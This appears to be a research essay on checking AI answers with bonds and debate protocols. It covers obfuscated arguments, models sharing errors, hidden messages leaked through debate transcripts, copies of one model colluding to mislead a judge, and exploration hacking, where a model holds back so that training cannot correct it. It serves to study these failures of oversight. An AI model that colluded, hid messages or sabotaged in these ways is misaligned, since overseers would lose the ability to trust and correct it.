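Audits look like the best value, but only if the gain from lying really is 20. If it is 900, the auditor has to check 90% of answers. Planted errors cost six times as much as audits in the example, but they protect against a gain of any size because someone checks every answer. They make more sense than audits when a liar's motives are unknown.

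### Cheaper checking and shared blind spots

Shi and Joo expect the problem to shrink as language models improve. They argue that the cost of finding an error will approach zero and the chance of detecting one will approach 100%. The inspection game partly supports their argument. If the cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.01 and the bond stays the same, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%.

Better models also make fewer honest mistakes, which reduces the reward for checking. If checking becomes ten times cheaper but errors become a hundred times rarer, checkers need a bond ten times larger to break even.

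A cheap check may also miss the error. If a check finds an existing error with probability *m*, the checking rate needed to deter lying is 16.7% divided by *m*, or 33% when *m* is one half. If *m* is below 16.7%, lying is profitable even when someone checks every answer, and making the checks free doesn't change this.

The average value of *m* can be misleading, because a dishonest solver can choose which error to make. If it has access to the checkers' models, it can test false answers on them and submit one they miss.

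There is good evidence that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it marked shared mistakes as correct. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

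A bond system needs only one challenger who notices the error, so it may catch shared mistakes better than a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

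The lone dissenter still has to win the dispute. On about 14% of the questions, at least one model was right but the majority vote was not. If the verifiers were a panel of the same models, a challenger with the right answer would lose the bond on those questions. Shi and Joo ask for independent and varied verifiers, but models from different companies may not be varied enough.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how much it helps to have a different model review the work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, most likely Claude Opus 4.6, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also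 could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

False alarms also make checking more expensive. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could judge whether long AI outputs met specific requirements. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports and another scored 89.4% on records of coding work, both close to the human annotators' scores. Each score is the average of a model's accuracy on requirements the output met and its accuracy on those it didn't.

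Suppose a checker is right 89.4% of the time about both true and false answers, and 1% of answers are false. Out of 1,000 answers, it correctly flags about 9 of the 10 false ones and wrongly flags about 105 of the 990 true ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. In a system with doubling bonds and no outside gain, a challenger needs a 67% chance of winning, so it shouldn't stake money on such a flag without a second, more careful check. If challenges were free, the final judge would have to hear 114 cases to find 9 errors.

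## What debate theorems require of the argument itself

A challenger who knows that an answer is wrong still has to show the judge where the error lies. With some arguments, nobody can.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a derivation of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so he is sure there is a bad step, but every step looks equally plausible to him. The judge has time to check only one step. If Bob picks that step at random, he has a 0.1% chance of winning, but he needs a 67% chance to break even on the first challenge under doubling bonds. At 0.1%, he would break even only if a win paid 999 times his stake. Alice can post a large bond with little risk because she wins 99.9% of the time, so the stakes deter Bob from challenging her even though he is right.

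Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. They ran debates between people, with human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either, so a second copy of her wouldn't help Bob find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. A quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that *x* is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a feasible time. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x*, where one of the factors must lie, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Whichever range Bob picks, she divides it into ten again. Both know that one of the original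 ten ranges contains a factor, but neither can tell which. Bob could instead show the judge the Miller-Rabin test, but in a messier subject he may have no refutation that simple.

A debate protocol must be sound, meaning that a false answer loses to an honest opponent, and complete, meaning that a true answer wins if its defender is honest. If the judge rejects every argument that is too long to check, the protocol is sound but not complete, because the judge can't tell long correct arguments from long flawed ones and rejects both. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness.

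### Writing out every step

Irving and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2018 by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the bad step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead requires that an honest debater be able to win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

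In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Bob looks for a bad step by going through the whole transcript and predicting how a person would judge each step. He then points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. For *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

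Alice can't obfuscate here because she has to show the work behind any claim about a whole range of numbers. If the rules prescribe the Miller-Rabin test, she has to write out that calculation, and Bob can find the false line. But the transcript would be too long for anyone to write if the rules prescribed trying every possible factor.

People also disagree with one another, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict how often they would say yes. Suppose she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one and predicts a 75% chance that a rater would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

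This version also limits how far small differences in human judgement can add up. If the chance of a yes changes by at most 1 percentage point on each question, the chance of a yes to the whole problem may change by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². Even with *K* = 1, the judge has to measure the raters' views to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million ratings under the published rules. The proof only requires that this number not grow with the length of the transcript, so a practical version could presumably accept less precision.

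Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a long legal contract as an example. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but a person needs to read only the passage that Bob disputes. Bonds could work well here because Bob has a good chance of winning once he has found a bad passage, so he can afford to post a bond, provided the reward covers the cost of reading the contract.

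The drawback is that Alice must write everything down. An AI that submits a large change to a program would have to document why each piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Some reasoning may have no version that is both short enough to write and simple enough for a person to follow.

### Letting Bob be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, the debaters again explore only part of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this for a fixed number of levels, until the judge rules on a single small claim. At each level, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted,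 and loses if the inconsistency is in the other direction.

In the prime example, Bob can say that *x* has no chance of being prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each range is equally likely to be the one, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she can't show that Bob is wrong without knowing where the flaw is.

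If Alice knew where the factor was, she could pick one of the other nine ranges and gain 0.1 every time. Bob would need the same knowledge to stop her. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving said the approach needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows, for instance because they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's thoughts or context.

### The reward ratio

The payoffs grow from one round to the next. The protocol sets a reward ratio of

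*r* = 1/*ρ*

where *ρ* measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its parts. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the opening answer carries a weight of 1/256. The next rounds carry 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's ruling carries 1.

These weights protect an honest Alice from a Bob who lies consistently. The early rounds compare Bob's estimates only with one another, so Alice may lose a little in each. But Bob must eventually either switch to the truth, which contradicts his earlier estimates, or have the judge check his estimate. Alice's gain at that point must make up for all her earlier losses. In the example, the final weight of 1 is three times the sum of the others.

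Doubling bonds have a similar property, since each new bond is larger than all the earlier ones together. But the debate's rules fix the weights in advance, so neither debater decides to raise. Neither can end the debate by conceding, so the growing weights can't make a liar give up early. The weights' growth rate also depends on the argument, whereas Reality.eth requires bonds to at least double whatever the question. Bob's probabilities are closer to the odds in Christiano's wagers, because both let an honest party express doubt without giving up the dispute.

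The growth also weakens the training signal. An honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels, while Bob can keep a lying Alice's average payoff close to zero. In the example, the difference is 1/256 of the final weight. Trainers need on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates, here 64, to get a useful signal.

### Stability

Alice's argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose a drug works if most studies find that it does, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the conclusion, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion requires all ten of its sub-claims to be true, a single error overturns it, and *ρ* is 10.

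Without stability, Bob can cheat an honest Alice. Suppose *x* is prime and Alice defends this by dividing the numbers into ten ranges, three times over. Bob falsely insists that exactly one range contains a factor. His estimate for the main claim is off by 100 percentage points, but those for the ranges are off by only 10 points, then 1, then 0.1. His estimates are consistent with each other, so when the debate reaches the judge, Alice gains only 0.001. With weights based on *ρ* = 4, she would have gained 1/256, or about 0.004, against an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying.

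Weights based on *ρ* = 10 would make the same lie unprofitable. But trainers would then need on the order of 1,000 debates, which is also the number of small ranges at the bottom of the argument, so they could check every range for the same effort.

Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The first version relied on conditional probabilities, while the July 2026 version uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

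Barnes didn't think the original protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post. She also objected that it rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition doesn't remove this objection, because *ρ* still grows with the number of steps that all have to be right. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They expected to find such arguments where many independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but asked whether a judge shown three pieces could tell if they were independent.

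"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

Bob's task is also harder than the description suggests, because the bound on his work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. That factor is 512 with three sub-claims and about a billion with ten, so a vote over 99 studies in a single step is infeasible. The theorem shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but the method that constructs it requires the true answers and so can't be run. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.

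### Picking a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but drop Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If this sensitivity, *ρ*, exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on it. At the last level, the judge checks a single claim.

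Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a statistical assumption. If she is wrong that most of them do, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counted in favour. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those, even if he has no idea which they are. For other kinds of argument, a linear program (a standard optimisation method) gives the best probabilities for each pick. Across *d* levels, he catches a lie with a probability of at least

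1/*ρ*^*d*

In a majority vote, *ρ* is the number of sub-claims that Alice says support her, divided by the smallest number of them that would have to be false to overturn the result. In a large vote that isn't very close, this is about *f*/(*f* − ½), where *f* is the share she says support her. If she claims 50 out of 99, a single false one is enough, so *ρ* is 50. With three levels of such votes, the required effort varies greatly:

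| Share said to support the claim | *ρ* | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 8.8% | 33 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.5% | 646 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 0.0008% | about 374,000 |

Li and colleagues claim that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question, meaning it is best whatever the other does. For Alice, this holds if she knows a stable argument for the true answer, since she then wins every run. For Bob, it holds only approximately, and only after many runs. In a single run, if Bob knew which sub-claim was false, he would do better to pick it than to follow the random rule. After enough runs, Bob almost certainly catches a lie by following the random rule, so no other strategy can improve on it by much.

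The size of a bond would have to depend on the number of runs. With *ρ* = 4 and a single run, a liar could escape 63 times out of 64, so the penalty would have to exceed 63 times the gain from lying. With 191 runs, a penalty of about 5% of the gain would be enough, but the judge might have to make 191 rulings on one answer.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To be right with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a checker needs at least (1 − 2*δ*)*ρ*^*d* human judgements. With *ρ* = 4, *d* = 3 levels and *δ* = 0.05, that is 58 judgements. The proof assumes that the bottom claims are all different and that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking. It also treats Bob and the judge as one checker, so the bound applies to their combined work. The human share could be smaller, because if Bob can predict what the judge would say, he might do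 most of the checking himself and bring a person only the lie he finds.

### Each question or the average

The theorems for the three protocols differ in what they promise:

| Protocol | What an honest Alice must supply | How Bob defeats a lie | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every step, written out | He checks the steps and points to the false one | Each question |
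| Prover-estimator debate | Stable sub-claims that she can answer | He uses a strategy fitted to this particular Alice | On average over many questions |
| Random picks | Stable sub-claims that she can answer | He follows a fixed rule and repeats it | Each question |

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. If the argument is stable and Alice can answer its sub-claims on nearly all questions, she answers more than a 1 − 5*ε* fraction of the questions correctly, where *ε* is a chosen tolerance. In training, developers can approximate this order of play by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In an open bond market, a fixed rule that works against any Alice is better suited, because Alice can change her strategy at any time and Bob may meet her only once.

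Whether a guarantee holds for each question or only on average matters when some lies are worth more than others. With *ε* = 0.2%, the theorem still allows Alice to be wrong on almost 1% of questions. If she cared only about the debate, she would have no reason to save her errors for the questions where they do the most harm, but she would if she wanted to sabotage a research programme, and this would be hard to detect from the average.

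### True answers with a hidden message

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts human judgements. They show that Alice can keep winning while her transcript also reveals something the debate was not about, but they don't show that this version produces wrong verdicts. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice proves that it is with evidence chosen to hint at neglected maintenance.

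In the mathematical model, Alice conveys a hidden yes or no by shifting every probability she reports slightly, up for yes and down for no. With *K* = 1, a shift of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, stays within the protocol's tolerance. Her chance of winning remains within about 1.3 percentage points of what an accurate run of the computation would give. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the shift and *T* the number of rounds. At the largest shift this theorem allows, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. A looser tolerance would reduce the resources the protocol needs but let information leak faster.

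Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent reports, which exposes a persistent shift even if each report looks fine on its own. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of debates, while an Alice whose shift is large enough for the window to detect wins at most 0.7%. The window has to cover more than 256 reports to catch shifts that the original rules allow, and a longer window means more work for the judge.

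The theorems cover only this protocol, but debaters in other protocols also have some freedom to choose among true arguments. A bond wouldn't discourage such choices, because Alice forfeits it only if her answer loses.

### Proofs with a single AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They instead use interactive proofs, in which one untrusted prover answers a checker's questions. Classical interactive proofs let a weak checker verify very large computations, but they require a precise mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method can verify every computation that depends on outside answers, such as human judgements. If the result depends on all of those answers being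 right, the checker has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to results that stay the same when a small share of the human answers is wrong, so the checker can verify a sample. Their most efficient protocol for this case requires a number of human answers proportional to one over that share. For a result that survives errors in 1% of the answers, that is on the order of 100 questions. This protocol is secure only against a prover with realistic computing power. Another protocol requires a single question, but only works if the outside answers follow a simple algebraic formula, which a database can be made to do.

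Their first condition closely resembles stability, and Li and colleagues show that it implies a limit on *ρ* for a single step. The two methods still cover different cases, because Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice split her claims as the debate proceeds. Without a second debater, the method doesn't need an honest opponent, but the argument must still not depend on one fragile step.

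### What a bonded debate would inherit

Bonds can pay Bob to read an argument, but they don't make a hidden error easier to find. A bonded debate would still need an argument that either has every step written out or remains sound when a few parts fail. The second kind, a stable argument, also requires an Alice who can answer every sub-claim correctly. A true answer may come with neither kind of argument, and an honest Alice would then lose her bond under a strict rule.

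Ensuring that Bob knows what Alice knows is also harder in a public dispute. Developers can have two copies of one model debate and show Bob Alice's reasoning, but an outside challenger may have a weaker model and see only the published answer. Irving expects that a stronger Alice could steer such an argument in ways that Bob can't counter. This is less of a problem with random picks, because Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument.

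All these theorems take the judge's answers as the standard of truth. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2025 post, asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could exploit that bias. Irving replied that debate only speeds up a much longer evaluation by people. If biased people would get the wrong answer even after checking everything, a debate that works perfectly will also reach that answer.

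However, bond systems could run the sensitivity check from Li and colleagues before anyone stakes money. The check would reject Alice's ten-range argument about *x* because of its form, without anyone having to find the factor.

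## What a stake means to an AI system

A debater backs down as the stakes rise only if it cares about losing them. Whether an AI system cares depends on what the stake is. In training, the stake is a reward, and in deployment it is usually the operator's money. An agent with its own account can lose only the money in that account.

### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an argument, the trainers score it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring arguments more likely. A lost stake is a low score. It takes nothing from the model and affects later debates only through that adjustment. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) discusses several ways to understand an AI's preferences. On the most literal interpretation, preferences are "whatever has been reinforced",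 so a model prefers not to lose only to the extent that training has made losing arguments less likely.

Rewards, unlike money, are free to the designer and have no upper limit, so a debater can always post a bond, whatever its size. But only the relative sizes of rewards matter, because multiplying every reward by a million leaves the best strategy unchanged. Many training methods also rescale rewards before using them.

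Escalation changes the relative sizes of rewards, because debates that end early have small rewards and debates that reach the judge have large ones. Suppose that in 99 of 100 training debates the loser gives up 1 unit, and that in the other, the bond reaches 32 and the loser gives up 21. That one debate affects the weights as much as 21 of the others combined and accounts for about 82% of the variance in rewards. The batch carries roughly as much information as 27 equally weighted debates.

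The extra weight also goes to long debates, where the judge may be least accurate. If the verdict in the longest debate is little better than chance, the largest contribution to the batch's training update is close to random.

Training can also teach a model to stop disputing. A challenger who stakes 2 units against 1 and wins half the time loses an average of 0.5 units per dispute, while one who stays out loses nothing. A model may therefore learn to stay out before it learns to argue well. Few debates then reach the judge, so the model gets little feedback to learn from.

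Its concessions also provide almost no evidence about whether it is wrong. Suppose the model concedes 99% of the time when it is wrong and 95% of the time when it is right. If it is wrong in half of all debates, a concession raises the probability that it is wrong from 50% to only 51%. A refusal to concede is stronger evidence, because the model is right in 83% of the debates where it refuses, but it refuses in only 3% of debates. Trainers could have the judge rule on a random sample of conceded debates and penalise concessions that the verdict contradicts. This would use up some of the judging time that escalation should save.

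### The operator's money

Once a model's weights are fixed after training, losing $10,000 today won't change how it answers questions tomorrow unless someone tells it about the loss. The money belongs to the operator, so only the operator has a reason to change anything.

This can still improve the answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a month, 1% of them are false, and challengers catch a sixth of the false ones. With a bond of 100 units per answer, the operator loses about 167 units a month and should be willing to pay up to that much each month for a model that makes no mistakes.

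A stake gives a model a weaker incentive when the model has aims that its operator doesn't share. The research agent that Buhl and colleagues worry about would be sabotaging the company that runs it. If the company had posted the bond, it would lose that money as well as the research.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that trade on blockchains, compares operator liability with compulsory insurance and with stakes that agents post themselves. It recommends relying on operators at first and moving gradually towards the other two. It objects to operator liability because operators would control their agents tightly, but tight control is an advantage if the aim is to verify answers. However, operators can control only what they can observe, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that holding people liable for agents they can't perfectly monitor may be unfair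 and ineffective.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests different penalties for different kinds of agents. Agents that are still learning can receive negative rewards. For agents built on language models, the paper suggests operational restrictions, such as rejecting their outputs or limiting who they can interact with. A restriction removes the opportunity to lie, so it doesn't depend on the model being averse to losses.

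### Agents with their own budgets

An agent that posts bonds from its own account has limited liability, since it can't lose more than the account holds. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for training groups of AI agents with stakes on a blockchain, uses the same deterrence condition as *EigenAI*, with the agent's own stake as the penalty. If an agent stakes its entire budget of 1,000 units, deterring it from cheating for a gain of 1,000 requires a detection rate above 50%. The required rate rises to about 91% for a gain of 10,000 and about 99% for a gain of 100,000. At any detection rate below 100%, a large enough gain makes cheating worthwhile.

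A small budget doesn't help a lie survive a dispute, though. With doubling bonds, an agent with 1,000 units that opens at 1 can then post 4, 16, 64 and 256. If a challenger then posts 512, the agent can't match it and loses 341 units, unless it calls the judge and wins. But this limit on its losses can make lying worthwhile in the first place. If a successful lie is worth 100,000 outside the debate, the agent gains on average as long as more than about 0.34% of such lies succeed. Challengers who don't know about the outside gain could easily miss that many.

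*BE-CTDE* permanently excludes an agent whose balance falls below a minimum. This works better against repeated cheating than against a single large lie. With a stake of 100, a gain of 20 and a 25% chance of detection, an agent that cheats every round loses 10 units per round on average. Starting from 1,000 units, it would take around 90 rounds to fall below a minimum of 100, and would have cheated undetected almost 70 times by then. If one of those undetected lies had been worth 100,000 units, exclusion would have come too late.

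An excluded agent may also return under another name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent could copy itself and acquire fresh credentials. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its identity this way. The agent weighs what it could take immediately against the future business it would lose, the cost of starting again and any stake. A good reputation attracts more work, so it gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

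The stakes would have to be large to deter an AI agent. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing AI agents that trade with one another, estimates that its prototype's stakes have a deterrent value of about $0.10 and acknowledges that they give no meaningful protection once real money is involved. It expects that at realistic stakes, only agents with cheap access to capital would take on high-risk work. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could instead forfeit computing credits, reputation, or pay held back until someone has verified the work. Agents would then have more kinds of things to lose, but their possible losses would still be limited.

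Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the standard remedy, compulsory insurance. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 100,000, an insurer would have to charge at least 1,000 a year, so the agent pays for the risk in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof agent gains nothing by buying it. But the premium encourages honesty only if the insurer can tell honest agents from dishonest ones, which is the problem the debate was supposed to solve.

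Making the owner pay beyond the agent's budget would also raise the limit on what a bond can deter in a debate, but a cap on the owner's liability would restrict this. "A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" suggests a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that capped the owner's liability, for AI agents. "How to Count AIs" also favours limited-liability companies for AI agents, but notes that existing legal doctrines can still expose their owners to claims.

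### Two copies of one model

The bonds assume that Alice and Bob each want to win. Suppose instead that they are copies of one model and both want a false answer to stand, which is worth 5 units to each of them. With the bonds from the first example, the results are:

| What happens | Alice's stakes | Bob's stakes | Shared gain | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob posts 8 and Alice concedes | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
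| Bob gives up after Alice's 4 | +2 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but the system burns a fifth of Bob's stake | +1.6 | −2 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Bob never disputes the answer | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An outsider posts 2 and Alice concedes | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first two rows, the stakes only move between Alice and Bob, so they cancel out in the joint total however large they are. If Bob cared only about his own total, he would expose the lie, which earns him 5 instead of 3, and larger stakes would strengthen that incentive. But Alice could pay him slightly more than 2 to stay quiet, and copies that care about their joint total wouldn't need a payment. A binding agreement on a blockchain could guarantee the payment.

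Burning part of the losing stake makes a staged dispute more expensive, but Bob can avoid the cost by staying silent. Requiring a dispute over every answer wouldn't fix this, because giving up would still cost the pair less than exposing Alice. If Bob exposes her after posting 8, the system burns a fifth of her 5 units, which costs the pair 1. If he gives up after she posts 4, the burn costs them only 0.4. The system burns part of the loser's stake whether or not the loser was lying.

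A payment to an outside challenger works better because the colluding pair loses it only when the lie fails. If Alice's opening bond is 1, outsiders would have to catch more than 91% of lies to make collusion unprofitable. If it is 100, they would have to catch just over 9%. A colluding pair acts as a single dishonest party, so catching its lies depends on an outsider with the means and motive to check.

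Rewards that compare the two agents don't remove the problem either. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents each get a high signal if the state of the world is 1. If it is 0, one of them, picked at random, gets a low signal. If both report high, each scores 7/9. If only one reports high, that agent scores 1/9 and the other scores 1. With an honest partner, the agent that sees the low signal scores 2/9 more by reporting it. This makes honesty an equilibrium, because an equilibrium only requires that neither agent can gain by deviating alone. But reporting the low signal lowers the partner's score by 6/9, so two copies that share their rewards gain 4/9 by hiding it. Larger rewards increase this gain in proportion.

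Bergemann and colleagues also describe setting two agents against each other by making each agent's reward depend on both agents' actions. This produces a single equilibrium in which both act almost exactly as the human wants. However, the proof requires the agents' biases to pull in opposite directions, and two copies of one model would normally share the same bias.

### Finding someone to argue for the truth

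In the comments on Christiano's wagers, cousin_it objected that the scheme works best for yes/no questions. On more complicated questions, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, which cousin_it found especially frightening if Alice and Bob were AIs. The solution seemed to require a way for a non-expert to check a malicious expert, rather than to choose between two experts.

Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth. He accepted that it fails even on a yes/no question if both experts want Judy to believe the same false answer. When there are more possible answers than experts, it is also less likely that any expert happens to favour the right answer. He wrote that the scheme in general relies on some proportion of experts arguing for the truth "because it is the truth".

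This might be reasonable in an open market. If 5% of potential challengers are honest in this sense and 60 of them look at an answer independently, the chance that at least one is honest is about 95%. But sixty copies of one model are not independent, and may well be all honest or all dishonest. The reply also implies that the stakes can help an honest expert be heard, but that some of the honesty has to come from another motive.

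Assigning one debater to each side doesn't guarantee that they really oppose each other, because a debater can argue its side badly on purpose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies debates between language models, lists its assumption of real opposition as a limitation, since more advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

### Exploration guarantees

If Bob colludes with Alice during training by keeping quiet about a flaw in her argument, he gives up the reward for winning. If he ever pointed out the flaw, training would reinforce that behavior. He can keep colluding only if he avoids trying it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, where a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce them.

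The safety case for debate needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. This would support the claim that training has come close to an equilibrium of the whole game and not merely stopped improving. Developers would only have to show that no much better strategy was within the model's reach, which spares them from having to define or detect scheming.

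Buhl and colleagues offer six early ideas for getting such a guarantee. One is to sample many arguments from a trusted model and keep the best. If the trusted model finds a flaw once in 50 attempts, the best of 100 attempts will include it 87% of the time, so a stronger debater that never mentions it looks suspicious. For a flaw that the trusted model finds once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.01%.

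Another idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But if Bob is colluding with her, he might still not try the winning attack, and Alice would pass the test. Other ideas include predicting how much reward further exploration would bring and examining the model's internal workings. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new methods for examining those workings, and they call the lack of a robust guarantee a major gap. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) later found evidence that holding back is a possible failure mode in sufficiently capable models.

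Escalating stakes don't make silence easier to detect, because raising every stake tenfold multiplies both the reward that Bob gives up and the random variation in rewards by ten.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a version of the sketch as a forum post, and a commenter argued that it moves much of the difficulty into the guarantee. Suppose an AI knows a password that the overseers could check if it told them. Revealing the password would earn a high reward, but no feasible amount of trial and error would produce it. A universal guarantee would have to make the AI reveal any such secret, which the commenter considered almost as hard as aligning the AI in the first place. The commenter thought developers could handle some cases at limited levels of capability. Another difficulty was knowing when to stop training, because debaters would probably keep improving with more of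 it.

The sketch answers only part of this objection. It assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman and a setting where a few mistakes do little harm, so it may not need a universal guarantee. But a model doesn't have to be extremely superhuman to know something its trainers couldn't find by sampling.

Other commenters worried that the debaters would cooperate to deceive the judge. One of the sketch's authors replied that the exploration guarantees were meant to address this. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could earn a higher reward by exposing it, so evidence that further exploration would bring no significant gain is also evidence against collusion. The author added that the team didn't yet know whether any of its ideas would work. The argument holds for flaws that the judge would recognise. If the judge would rule for the false answer anyway, Bob loses no reward by keeping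 quiet, and further exploration might only uncover better ways to mislead.

The judge may also be a model, trained to imitate human verdicts, and it could join the collusion. The author thought that the same guarantees could in principle cover the judge, and that it might not be capable enough to hold back during training. The second point is plausible while the judge's task requires only human-level judgement in a narrow field. But the judge's limited capability gives less protection if a much stronger debater can manipulate it without its cooperation.

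Holland and colleagues show that a debater can also pursue a hidden aim without reducing its chance of winning. Such an aim would leave no gap in the rewards, so even a perfect exploration guarantee would not help detect it.

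## Experiments with language models

Escalating stakes reduce the judge's work only if debaters that will probably lose expect to lose. The most direct evidence comes from debates in which language models rated their own chances of winning.

### Both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions and state how likely they were to win. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the debates took place between February and May 2025. Prasad and Nguyen adapted six motions from the World Schools Debating Championships. One would put all G20 countries into a single carbon market, and another would cap any individual's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15%.

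Each model gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two models wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, so neither had seen the other's latest one. After every speech, each model estimated its chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100, which the prompt called a bet, and explained the number in a private note.

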